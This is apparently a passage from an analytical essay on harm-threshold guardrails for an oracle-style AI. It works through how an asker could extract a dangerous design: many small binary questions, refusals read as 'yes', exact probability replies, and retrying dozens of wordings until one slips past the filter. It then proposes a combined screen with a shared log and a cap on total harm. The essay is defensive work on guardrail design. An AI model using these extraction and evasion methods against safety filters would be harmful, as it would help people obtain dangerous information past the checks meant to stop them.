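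The system is designed to have no memory of earlier questions, to keep it from developing lasting goals, and it gives identical answers to identical questions. It would let all ten binary questions through unless the operators included the log in each one.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines this guardrail exactly, in a form where the history of past questions is optional. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold, α, or more, compared with withholding it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.

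Even with a complete log, a threshold on each answer allows small steps to add up. Suppose that the probability of harm equals the asker's chance of naming the dangerous design, and that the system counts only what he has learned so far:

| Halving | Candidates left | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 512 | 0.694 |
| Fourth | 64 | 0.701 |
| Fifth | 32 | 0.709 |
| Seventh | 8 | 0.762 |
| Eighth | 4 | 0.847 |

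With α at 0.8, the system allows seven halvings and leaves the asker with 8 candidates. To stop after the fourth, α would have to lie between 0.701 and 0.709, and nobody can estimate the probability of harm that precisely. A limit on the total rise in log-odds is easier to set, because any value between 2.79 (the rise from 1,024 candidates to 64) and 3.50 (the rise from 1,024 to 32) would stop the asker there. Bengio and colleagues distinguish α from a second limit on the risk of the whole deployment. Their formula also includes harm that happens later, after other answers, so a very good predictor could anticipate the remaining questions and refuse earlier. But their safety theorem concerns the danger that training produces a harmful predictor, and they leave misuse by people out of its scope.

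The guardrail's refusals can also leak information, because the system calculates the harm from the actual answer. With 128 candidates left and a limit of 1 in 64 on the probability of harm, it would answer "no" to the question about 63 designs but withhold a "yes", so the 21-question attack would work against it. Bengio and colleagues say that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but that assumption fails here. If the system took into account that the asker would read a refusal as "yes", the rule would let it say "yes", because doing so would add almost no harm compared with refusing.

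Scientist AI replies with probabilities, which can carry much more information than a "yes" or "no". An asker could request the probability that a number drawn at random tomorrow from 0 to 1,023 will be lower than the number of the dangerous design. If the design is number 300, the exact reply is 300/1,024, or about 29.3 per cent, which identifies the design in one question. A guardrail should catch such a blatant question, but the operators could also round every probability to the nearest 10 per cent, which leaves 11 possible replies.

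The guardrail's advantage is that nobody has to list the secrets in advance. If its predictions are good enough, it can judge dangers its operators never thought of. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if operators have a trusted system that capable, it is unclear why they would use the untrusted one. It also asks why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second one to check it. A trustworthy oracle would still need that check, because a truthful reply can help somebody build a bomb.

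The same paper argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that sometimes people can find out how harmful an action is only by carrying it out. An asker needs only one wording that gets through. If the guardrail underestimates the harm for 2 per cent of the ways to word a dangerous question, and its errors are independent, somebody who tries 100 wordings has an 87 per cent chance of finding one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes defenses such as a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain and an automatic refusal when a question rests on a nearly impossible premise. An operator could also limit the number of attempts.

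### Combining the rules

The proposals fail in different places, so an operator could combine them. For yes-or-no questions, the screen might work like this:

1. An asker submits a question. The oracle hasn't seen it yet.
2. The guardrail imagines somebody who has read every answer in the shared log. It estimates the probability of harm if that person also got a "yes", and again if he got a "no".
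3. If either estimate is above a fixed limit, the system refuses. The limit applies to the total probability of harm, so small steps can't add up.
4. Otherwise the oracle answers, and the system adds the question and the answer to the log.

In the battery case, a guardrail with accurate estimates would allow four halvings in total, and its refusals would reveal nothing. The manufacturer with design 17 would get no answer unless she asked about a large enough group. The operators could put the block questions into the log first, as the college could do with its most useful totals.

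Step 2 takes two estimates for a yes-or-no question and 11 for a rounded probability. It doesn't work for questions that need a page of explanation. For those, the operators have to either refuse whole subjects without looking at the answers, or have a reviewer read each answer first and accept that some refusals will reveal information.
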